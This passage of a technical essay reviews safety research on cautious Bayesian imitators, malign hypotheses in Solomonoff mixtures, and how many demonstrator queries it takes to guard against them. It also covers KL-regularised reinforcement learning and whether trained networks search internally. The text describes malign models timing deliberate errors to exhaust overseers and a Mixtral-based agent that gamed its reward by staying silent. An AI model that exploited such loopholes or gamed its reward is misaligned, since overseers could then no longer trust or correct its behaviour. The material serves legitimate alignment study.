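E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and the sum runs over all future steps. Since the sum of the cubes is finite, θ_t must tend to zero. The imitator may still ask infinitely often. For example, if θ_t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

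Asking the demonstrator also gives malign models a little influence. Suppose a retained model in the example gave steering a probability of 1 and braking a probability of 0. The minimums would then be 0.1 for steering and 0 for braking, so the imitator would ask with probability 0.9. Including the times when the imitator asks and the demonstrator steers, the total probability of steering would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, nearly double the demonstrator's 0.1. In general, the total probability of an action is at most (1 + θ_t) times the demonstrator's. Each of these factors is at most 2, but their product can become large over a long life.

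This helps explain why the last theorem is weaker than one might want. It covers any event that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator always acted, and it assumes that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. For a fixed number of steps, as the event's probability under the demonstrator falls to zero, the upper bound on its probability under the imitator also falls to zero, but extremely slowly. The guarantee is strongest for things the demonstrator would never do.

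### How much the theorem assumes

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions about each booking, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Her answers are random, with probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 that depend on the client and the question, so there are 3^12, or about half a million, possible models. A client quits when the recommendations clearly don't follow the right probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α = 10^(−14), the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit.

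The imitator was very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the true model gave a particular set of answers a probability of 0.22, but the imitator used 0.11 because it still retained a model with about one four-millionth of the true model's weight.

The theorem does not explain this good result. If all the models start with equal weight, its bound on the sum of the cubes is about 2 × 10^50, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 in 32,768 steps anyway. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better bound exists. They suggest that watching the demonstrator for a while first would often help. If half the models confidently predict the wrong action, one observation roughly doubles the true model's weight. But if the wrong models each err at a different time, that weight grows only slightly with each observation.

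The theorem also assumes realisability, meaning that the true model is in the set. If it isn't, all the retained models may assign a significant probability to a disastrous action, and the imitator could then take it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computer's model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough, provided that it also gives the disaster a low probability, but they don't prove it. The designers must also estimate w to choose α, and there is no general method for estimating it. If α is too large, the imitator may drop the true model, and if it is too small, the imitator asks too often.

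### The price in questions

In the discussion of the theorem, one participant described a case in which no method can avoid asking constantly. There are N decisions and N equally likely models of a deterministic demonstrator, one of which is correct. On every decision, one model's prediction differs from all the others. On all but one of the decisions, that model is wrong and the others are right. On the remaining decision, the model that differs is the correct one, and the action the others predict would be catastrophic. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision this is, so it has to ask about every one.

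The number of questions therefore grows as 1/w, which would be unworkable if, as the participant guessed, a correct model of a human has prior weight below 2^(−10^14). The bounds for exact Bayesian prediction grow only with log(1/w), because in that setting every wrong guess counts equally, whatever its consequences.

Cohen agreed with the conclusion but found the case unrealistic as a description of the whole learning process. He expected at least half of the models that start with more weight than the truth to fail on the first observation, if that observation were, say, a paragraph of ordinary text. As long as observations keep eliminating models at this rate, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of such models. This phase ends only when all the remaining models can predict correctly and some of them err deliberately. From then on, the number of questions depends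 on the weight of the malign models relative to the true one.

A reply attributed to the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy turns this into a calculation. It assumes a deterministic demonstrator with two actions, 0 and 1. The true model has a prior weight of at least δ, and the predictor discards every model below that. The malign models have a total weight of at most ε. The reply also assumes that any predictor made only of the non-malign models would be safe, and that asking is always safe.

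Let p0 and p1 be the total prior weights of the models that still fit the data and predict 0 and 1, respectively. The predictor outputs 0 if p0 > p1 + ε or if none of these models predicts 1. It outputs 1 if p1 > p0 + ε or if none of them predicts 0. Otherwise, it makes a query. If p0 exceeds p1 by more than ε, p0 would still be larger after removing all the malign models, so those models can't have determined the output.

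While the remaining weight is much larger than ε, the predictor asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the weight. Reducing the weight to about ε takes roughly log2(1/ε) questions. After that, each answer eliminates at least one model with a weight of δ or more, and there is room for only about ε/δ of them. The total is roughly

log2(1/ε) + ε/δ.

For ε = 2^(−10) and δ = 2^(−20), this is 10 + 1,024, or about 1,000 questions. If ε/δ is 2^100, it is about 10^30 questions, which would take a demonstrator 40 trillion years to answer at a billion a second. The participant who had described the difficult case accepted this result for deterministic demonstrators. With random demonstrators, malign imitators could shift probabilities slightly instead of making outright errors, so the participant expected about (ε/δ)² questions, or about a million in the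 first example.

Besides asking questions, a system that normally runs one hypothesis would have to run enough of them to include the true one, which could multiply the computation it needs by ε/δ. The assumption that asking is always safe may also fail, for example if many systems that people depend on stop to ask at the same moment.

### Is the ratio small?

Participants in the discussion disagreed mostly about ε/δ. The one who raised the problem thought there was a significant chance that this ratio is 2^100 or more. If a model of a human takes a trillion bits, 100 bits is one part in ten billion of its length. It would be surprising if the shortest honest and malign models were closer in length than that. Cohen's best guess was that malign models are longer because they compute the truth as a subroutine. But as explained earlier, a program can be shorter than its own subroutines.

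Kosoy at first argued that an enormous ratio would mean we almost certainly live in a malign simulation, which would be a much bigger worry than AI. She withdrew this after accepting that a malign hypothesis can save bits on the rule for reading data out of a world, even if the world is no easier to describe. She then proposed a prior that removes this saving by drawing the reading rule separately from the world. The world comes from Solomonoff's prior, and the rule is a large finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory, with random transitions. Every hypothesis then has a complicated reading rule that takes about the same number of bits to specify.

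The other participant had considered something similar but had trouble with giant worlds that run every possible program. A complicated reading rule could pick out whichever program the hypothesis needs, apparently without making the hypothesis less probable. Kosoy answered that it does become less probable, because picking out an n-bit program takes a particular automaton of about n states, and the chance of finding it among m random states is roughly m^(−n). For n = 100 and m = 1,000, that is 10^(−300), whereas writing the program out directly has a probability of about 10^(−30).

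The participant still feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy expected most flaws to be harmless, because simulators who evolved in universes that a flawed prior favours would tend to share its bias and choose their targets accordingly. Neither had a proof. Like Solomonoff's prior, the proposed one is impractical because nobody can compute with it.

The number of questions also depends on when malign models err. If a thousand of them make the same false prediction on the same day, one answer eliminates them all, but if their errors fall on different days, it takes a thousand answers. The formula assumes the worst case. If instead the malign models started with 2^100 times the true model's weight and each answer eliminated 1 per cent of their remaining weight, about 6,900 questions would be enough to reduce their weight to the true model's.

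Cohen thought the errors would probably bunch together to some extent, because some moments are much better than others for influencing the world. Spreading the errors out would help malign models as a group by exhausting the demonstrator, but no individual model gains by contributing. Hubinger asked why such capable models wouldn't coordinate. Cohen replied that they don't interact, and that a model that didn't cooperate would benefit just as much from the others' cooperation. Another participant suggested that a malign model might prefer another malign model's success to the operators ending the experiment. Cohen considered this possible but uncommon, since a world arranged for one random goal is probably worth very little by the standards of another.

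The imitator asks a question because a retained model disagrees. While it retains the true model, a false prediction therefore makes it ask whenever the prediction would otherwise have changed what it does. The opposing argument was that a predictor that can ask only a billion questions can't guard two billion good opportunities, so a competent malign model should find one at which the predictor is unlikely to ask. But the imitator doesn't ration its questions among dangerous moments. The danger is that the operators tire of answering and raise α until the imitator drops the true model. Whether they would be tempted to do this depends, again, on the ratio.

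### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

Many systems combine an imitator with an agent that maximises reward. Developers often fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding good outputs while penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which it learned by predicting human text. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of

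log2(agent's probability ÷ imitator's probability)

over what the agent does. If the agent always does something to which the imitator gives a probability of 1/1,000, the divergence is about ten bits.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is unsafe with a Bayesian imitator, however trustworthy the people it imitates, partly because an agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never presses a certain button, but the imitator can't rule out a press and gives it a probability of 1/1,000. An agent that presses the button with that same probability has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

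Their main theorem shows how far an agent can exploit this uncertainty. Take any hypothesis ν in a Solomonoff mixture and an event E that has never happened. Another hypothesis, ν′, agrees with ν until E happens, then searches for a policy whose expected value exceeds some target and follows it. The extra code takes

Δ = K(objective) + K(E) + K(target) + d bits,

where "target" stands for a number that the search needs in order to know when to stop, and d is a small constant for the search itself and some logic. Since ν and ν′ have made identical predictions so far, ν′ still has at least 2^(−Δ) of ν's weight. The same holds for every ν, so at least that fraction of the mixture predicts that the demonstrator will start following the high-value policy after E. An agent that does follow it therefore has a total divergence of at most about Δ bits.

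These modified hypotheses are mesa-optimisers that search for policies, which are programs. With Δ = 100, they hardly affect the imitator's own behaviour, since it would switch to the new policy about once in 10^30 times. But an agent that seeks reward can choose the policy deliberately, with a total penalty of 100 bits over its lifetime, or 0.0001 bits per action over a million actions. The hypotheses don't need to plan any deception, because the motive for choosing the policy comes from the agent outside the mixture.

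More demonstrations help very little. They only add simple events to the data, so that the simplest event still unprecedented takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that event's shortest description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, a date in the next century is easy to describe and absent from all data collected so far.

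They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward the more positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned the agent half the maximum reward. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

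With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, so the student also said nothing and the neutral scores accumulated. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself gave further silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent learned this only partly. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the original model's teaching was preferred to the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time. A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour to which the imitator gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence.

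The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that no demonstrator would show. It doesn't test the claim that the best policies are simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. Mixtral also doesn't do exact Bayesian inference, and no agent in the experiment was capable of anything dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues proposed measuring the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator of 2021. As long as that imitator retains the true model, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so the agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. An agent within 20 bits of the imitator is therefore also within 20 bits of the demonstrator. If the retained models disagree too much, there may be no policy that satisfies the limit, and the agent then has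 to stop and ask. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to approximate such an imitator. They thought a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses, they were reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible.

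## Inner search and inner learning in trained predictors

Nobody can run an exact Solomonoff mixture, but researchers can train a neural network to predict sequences and then examine how it works. Such a network might learn from the sequence it is reading, compare possible actions before choosing one, or assemble a new program for the task in front of it. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. For example, Laplace's rule learns without comparing alternatives, while a chess engine can search through moves without learning from them.

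### Learning from the sequence so far

Suppose someone trains a network on many sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin with a bias drawn at random between 0 and 1, and then freezes the network's parameters. To predict a new coin's tosses well, the frozen network has to estimate the coin's bias from the tosses so far. Laplace's rule is the best possible predictor on average.

This is a special case of a general result. Let ξ be the mixture of all the training sources, weighted by how often each occurs. The average log loss of any predictor ρ is

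H(ξ) + KL(ξ‖ρ),

where H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture, a loss that no predictor can avoid, and KL(ξ‖ρ) is the divergence of ρ from ξ. The second term is zero only if ρ makes the same forecasts as ξ. A network that reaches the minimum therefore predicts like a Bayesian whose hypotheses are the training sources. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review a series of experiments on this result, many of them their own. They stress that it assumes that the network can represent ξ and that training succeeds in finding it.

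In one of these experiments, Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs, networks that read one symbol at a time and update a memory, on coin tosses. The networks matched the exact Bayesian forecasts for new coins, and their internal states corresponded to running counts of heads and tails. These results are good evidence of inner learning because they cover both what the networks store and what they predict. In a later experiment, the coin's bias changed at unannounced moments. LSTMs and transformers, the type of network behind large language models, came within about 0.01 nats of the exact Bayesian method's total loss over 256 symbols.

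In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Solomonoff induction. If the training sequences are the outputs of random programs on a universal machine, ξ is M itself. They designed a programming language with seven instructions, generated random programs in it, and ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. These limits made their target a kind of cut-off inductor. They trained five types of network in three sizes, each network on 64 million sequences (500,000 batches of 128).

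Larger networks generally predicted the outputs better, and all of them had a lower log loss than a benchmark based on the prior weight of the program behind each sequence. An exact mixture would always do at least as well as this benchmark, because it also counts every other program with the same output. A good approximation should therefore beat the benchmark, but beating it doesn't show how close the approximation is. Training on random programs also slightly improved transformers' accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

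Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on sources in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. Context-tree weighting is the exact Bayesian method for these sources, and the largest transformer and LSTM matched it almost perfectly on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed badly, while context-tree weighting works at any length. The transformers therefore hadn't learned the same algorithm, even though their forecasts were almost identical on the shorter sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to how transformers encode the position of each symbol.

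None of these results suggests that the networks list programs and run them. The seven-instruction language has about 8 × 10^16 programs of 20 instructions, far more than any network could run side by side. Grau-Moya and colleagues observe that this naive approach would need a wide network with as many layers as the programs have steps. But they cite evidence that transformers can find shortcuts. For a finite automaton, a transformer can reproduce T steps with a number of layers that grows only as log T. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

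*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) also proposes training on the output of random computations. Its theory uses machines that print a complete string and halt, instead of the monotone machines of Solomonoff induction.

### Gradient descent inside a network

A network can also learn from its input by a procedure that resembles its own training. Suppose a prompt lists pairs (x_i, y_i) on a straight line through the origin and asks for the y that goes with a new x. Gradient descent can start with a slope of w = 0 and reduce the error ½ Σ (w · x_i − y_i)². After one step of size r, the slope is r · Σ x_i · y_i, so the prediction for the new x is

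r · Σ y_i · (x_i · x).

This is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by the product of its own x_i and the new x. A transformer's attention layers also compute weighted sums of earlier items, so a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, and a stack of them can carry out several. With the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and a step size of 0.05, the first three steps give slopes of 1.4, 1.82 and 1.946, approaching the true slope of 2.

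In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues reported procedures of this general kind in trained transformers and called them mesa-optimisation. According to Genewein and colleagues, the procedures resembled gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and with preconditioning, which rescales the steps to suit the data. The term fits the 2019 definition fairly well if the network uses a measure of error to improve a series of candidate slopes. But the objective is only to fit the examples in the prompt, so the finding isn't evidence that the network has wider aims.

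Such a search can also be hard to distinguish from a formula. With a step size of 1/14, the first step in the example gives a slope of 28/14 = 2, the exact answer. With ideal preconditioning, gradient descent on this kind of problem reduces to the textbook formula for the best-fitting line, with no series of candidates. Akyürek and colleagues found that the learning algorithms inside transformers approach Bayesian estimators as the networks get larger. A network's forecasts alone therefore can't show which method it uses.

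Some researchers find inner learning unsurprising. In an earlier discussion of networks that choose among slot machines with unknown payouts, one critic compared such a network to a program that plays Pong using the ball's position. Any good policy for the slot machines has to use information about which ones pay, so in the critic's view the result was almost no evidence that a network contains a search algorithm. Others argued that inner learning should be common because the training algorithm changes the parameters only after the network has acted. If acting well requires learning, the network has to do that learning itself. For example, predicting what a person will write next may require working out from the text so far what they are trying to do.

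Large language models learn from their prompts, but not exactly as a Bayesian would. For data whose order doesn't matter, a Bayesian's present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after one more observation. Laplace's rule, for example, gives heads a probability of 4/5 after three heads. That probability will become 5/6 after another head or 4/6 after a tail, and the expected value is 4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 4/6 = 4/5. Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically violate this condition. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a network that has reached the lowest possible training loss. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it leaves open how well the theory describes actual language models.

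### Looking ahead in chess

Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on about 530 million positions from ten million chess games. Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine, supplied a value for each position or move. The networks, which had up to 270 million parameters, played strongly, though not as well as Stockfish, and solved difficult puzzles without a separate search routine. Most of the test positions were new, so the networks couldn't have memorised the answers.

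This success doesn't show that the networks search. Stockfish searched to produce the training values, but a network could learn to estimate those values from features of the position without considering any line of play. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear how much these models search.

Researchers can investigate this by training a probe, a small model that predicts some piece of information from a network's internal activity. In Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, a probe might detect the route along which a network is about to push a box. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A stronger test is to overwrite the network's representation of the route with a different route. If the network then pushes the box along the new route, the representation affects what the network does. If the network's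 behaviour doesn't change, the representation may be a by-product.

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found evidence of learned look-ahead in the network of Leela Chess Zero, another chess engine. Its middle layers represented future positions as well as the current one. Cruz later studied the look-ahead mechanisms in more detail. Genewein and colleagues take the findings as evidence of a computation related to search, but say that nobody has fully characterised it.

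Look-ahead alone doesn't meet the 2019 definition of an optimiser. A network could predict one likely continuation without comparing it with another, as a player does when expecting an opponent to recapture a piece. To demonstrate a search, one would need to find at least two candidate moves inside the network and an evaluation of each, and show that changing an evaluation changes the move. Similarly, in the 2025 dispute over whether language models are mesa-optimisers, one participant was unconvinced by evidence that they plan ahead, because a system might look ahead purely to predict well.

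### Assembling programs inside a network

A network constructs a program only if it assembles a procedure that training had not already stored, and a different one when the task changes, so selecting one of its learned procedures doesn't qualify.

This is difficult to test from a network's outputs alone. Suppose a network has learned ten operations on lists, such as sorting and reversing, and has to apply two of them in a given order. If it has practised only 60 of the 100 possible sequences and can also do the other 40, it must be combining operations in some way. But it might just have two identical stages, each of which reads the name of an operation and performs it. Stronger evidence for construction would require finding an internal description of the whole procedure and showing that editing it changes what the network does.

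Genewein and colleagues report two findings that are closely related to this question. Shinnick and colleagues found that transformers trained on procedurally generated data develop modular structures for algorithmic reasoning. Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of reinforcement-learning agents as they improved, and the transformer could then improve at tasks with its own parameters frozen. Training produced the modular structures in the first case and the learning algorithm in the second, so neither finding is direct evidence that a network constructs new programs while it reads its input.

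Transformers can in principle represent very general computations. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a mapping from computable probability distributions to transformer parameters, using transformers that imitate Turing machines. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, cite a proof that a recurrent network with 1,058 neurons can imitate a universal machine. A network with suitable parameters could therefore run a program supplied in its input. These proofs show that such parameters exist, but they don't show that gradient descent finds them.

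Language models that write code construct programs as output. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, for example, the language model prints source code, so anyone can run the programs and group those that behave identically. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* argues that some systems from leading developers, including Fable and Astra, are no longer purely statistical language models because they also build explicit models such as programs. This claim is about the whole system, not what happens inside the network when it predicts the next word.

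### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Wan and Mei (2025) make the strongest theoretical claim. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, they present one theorem that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior and another that predicting the next word approximates Solomonoff induction.

Their construction uses the equivalence between prediction and compression. A predictor with a log loss of 1,000 bits on a text x can compress x to about 1,000 bits. Wan and Mei consider programs that consist of this compressed text, a count of the steps needed to unpack it, and a random seed for generating a continuation. They add up the weights of these programs for all possible seeds and call the total M̄(x). All these programs are also in the sum that defines M(x), so

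M̄(x) ≤ M(x).

Training reduces the log loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises M̄(x) towards M(x).

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't show that M̄(x) ever gets close to M(x). It also doesn't depend on anything special about language models. A predictor that treats every symbol as a fair coin toss also gives a lower bound on M(x), and any better predictor gives a higher one.

The programs are short only because Wan and Mei build the trained model into the universal machine. A model with seven billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits to write out, and the program lengths don't include these bits. Sterkenburg complained about this kind of freedom when he said that any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of machine.

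The second theorem also requires the ratio of two lower bounds to be close to the ratio of the true values. Suppose M(x) = 0.2 and M(x1) = 0.1, so the correct forecast of a 1 is 0.5. The lower bounds 0.1 and 0.01 are valid, but their ratio gives a forecast of 0.1. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors*, a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes that M̄ is already close to M. That assumption covers most of what a reader would want proved, so the theorems give little support to the claim.

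Wan and Mei also found that a model classified texts better when its prompt used examples it had been less confident about. This finding is useful for choosing examples, but it doesn't test whether the model weights programs by length.

Young and Witbrock more cautiously propose the approximation as a hypothesis, and they discuss existing evidence without running new experiments. In support, they cite evidence that large networks contain smaller subnetworks that perform well when trained alone, so training might work by giving more influence to useful programs already present. They also suggest averaging the parameters of networks that imitate different Turing machines, but acknowledge that the result couldn't track each machine's state separately. Against the hypothesis, they cite the transformers' failure on long sequences and difficulty with tasks that need more than a fixed amount of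 memory. They consider whether a transformer might instead be a mixture of simpler machines, such as finite automata.

Training data matters too, because minimising log loss moves a predictor towards the mixture of whatever sources produced the data, and human text isn't the output of randomly sampled programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the programs can be drawn from almost any computable distribution that gives every finite program a positive probability, and the resulting mixture will still equal M for some universal machine. Genewein and colleagues therefore see training on large and varied collections of text as training on a biased but approximately universal distribution. They concede that no such collection covers the outputs of all computable programs, and that a network with a limited context isn't universal.

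Compression experiments give some support to their view. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on text, without training it further on images or audio. It compressed small images to 48.0 per cent of their original size and audio to 21.0 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent for PNG and 30.3 per cent for FLAC. But at two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and each test set was only one gigabyte, so the model plus the compressed data is far larger than the original data. Solomonoff induction penalises longer programs, whereas ordinary training doesn't penalise larger networks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proposes adding such a penalty to the training objective. It also cites studies on both sides of whether networks favour simplicity without one.

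### Measuring language models against enumerated programs

Two studies from 2026 compare language models with mixtures small enough to calculate. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a language with five instructions. They calculated the exact posterior after each example and compared it with language models' probabilities.

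The tests covered 105 configurations, with models ranging from 0.8 billion to 675 billion parameters as well as frontier systems. The models answered up to 92 per cent of the questions correctly. But in 45 of the 46 configurations that exposed their probabilities, these were further from the exact posterior than a forecast giving 0, 1 and "end" equal chances. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the posterior. They also stopped solving about one task for every two they newly solved, compared with one for every nine under exact updating.

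The prompt told the models that a single fixed program had produced the examples, but not which language it was written in or how programs were weighted. As Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge, a model could therefore differ from their posterior only because it started with a different prior. To reduce this problem, they also measured how many bits each model lost on the correct answers. A Bayesian predictor that gives the true deterministic hypothesis a prior weight of at least 1/1,024 can lose at most ten bits in total. The models lost more than that on 86.7 per cent of 23,998 sequences. This rules out a prior weight that large on those sequences, but not a much smaller one.

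*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* reports a similar test of 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. It uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a counting rule much like Laplace's, as a benchmark. If a mixture gives this code a weight of 0.1, the mixture's log loss cannot exceed the code's by more than log2(10), or 3.32 bits. After 24 symbols, the best model's log loss already exceeded the code's by 4.5 bits, the median model's by 36.5 and the worst model's by 128.

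However, a mixture could give the code less than a tenth of its weight. The three models nearest the 3.32-bit limit levelled off 7 to 13 bits behind over 256 symbols, which would fit weights between about 1/128 and 1/8,192. The models that kept falling further behind are stronger evidence against a fixed mixture, because a fixed mixture's disadvantage must eventually stop growing. Even so, no finite test can rule out a mixture that gives the code a small enough weight. Zenil and Ozelim worked on both studies and favour methods that search explicitly for programs, so tests from other groups would be useful.

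Participants in the 2025 dispute also disagreed about what kind of induction language models do. One thought of it as something like Solomonoff induction with a good prior, but expected it to fall somewhere between that and logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical claims. The other doubted that current models do either, even approximately. In this view, training resembles updating a prior over circuits, and the circuits that training selects do some induction themselves. How these circuits weight hypotheses is hard to determine, but severe limits on computation must affect the weighting.

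The second view fits the evidence better. The trained networks match exact Bayesian methods where an efficient algorithm exists, but stop matching them as the sequences get longer. One would expect this from fast, specialised learners, not from a general search through programs.

### Between networks and the ideal mixture

A Solomonoff mixture contains a copy of any trained network that learns or looks ahead, but the copy may have negligible weight. Gradient descent tends to find networks that it can reach through small improvements, whereas the mixture gives more weight to shorter programs. A network with billions of parameters can be encoded as a short program only if the code and data that produced it are short.

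If a network contained no search, we could infer equally little about the mixture. When the data are shortest tours through 20 points, the mixture gives almost all its weight to a brute-force search, but no transformer could do that much computation before outputting its next word.

The guarantees for the mixture don't fully carry over to networks either. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor ρ whose average log loss is within η bits of the mixture's. If the true source μ has a prior weight of w, the total squared error of ρ on that source is at most about

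1.1 · (log2(1/w) + η/w).

The first term is the usual overhead of learning. The second can be very large for a source with a small weight, and Li and Teng prove that it is unavoidable in the worst case.

The proof uses an opening sequence to which the mixture assigns a very low probability. Suppose that probability is 2^(−40), and a predictor matches the mixture everywhere except on the million symbols after that opening, where it guesses at random. Each random guess adds at most one bit to the log loss, and only when the opening occurs, so the average log loss rises by less than a millionth of a bit. But if the actual data do begin that way and are deterministic, the predictor gives each of the next million symbols a probability of only one half.

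The extra error, averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weights, is only of order η. A network can therefore do well on a broad benchmark and still fail completely on a rare kind of task. If every kind of task is at most C times as common in use as it was in training, the bound is of order log C + C · η. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add synthetic examples of important but rare tasks to the training data.

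The same calculation applies to deliberate errors. After the rare opening, a network could give the correct next symbol a probability of only one in 1,000. This would add at most about ten bits to the loss on one sequence in 10^12, so the average training loss would barely change. In an exact mixture, a malign program can mislead users only if it has enough posterior weight to outweigh the benign ones. A trained network does not weigh programs against each other in this way when it is in use, and its training may never have included the input that triggers the error.
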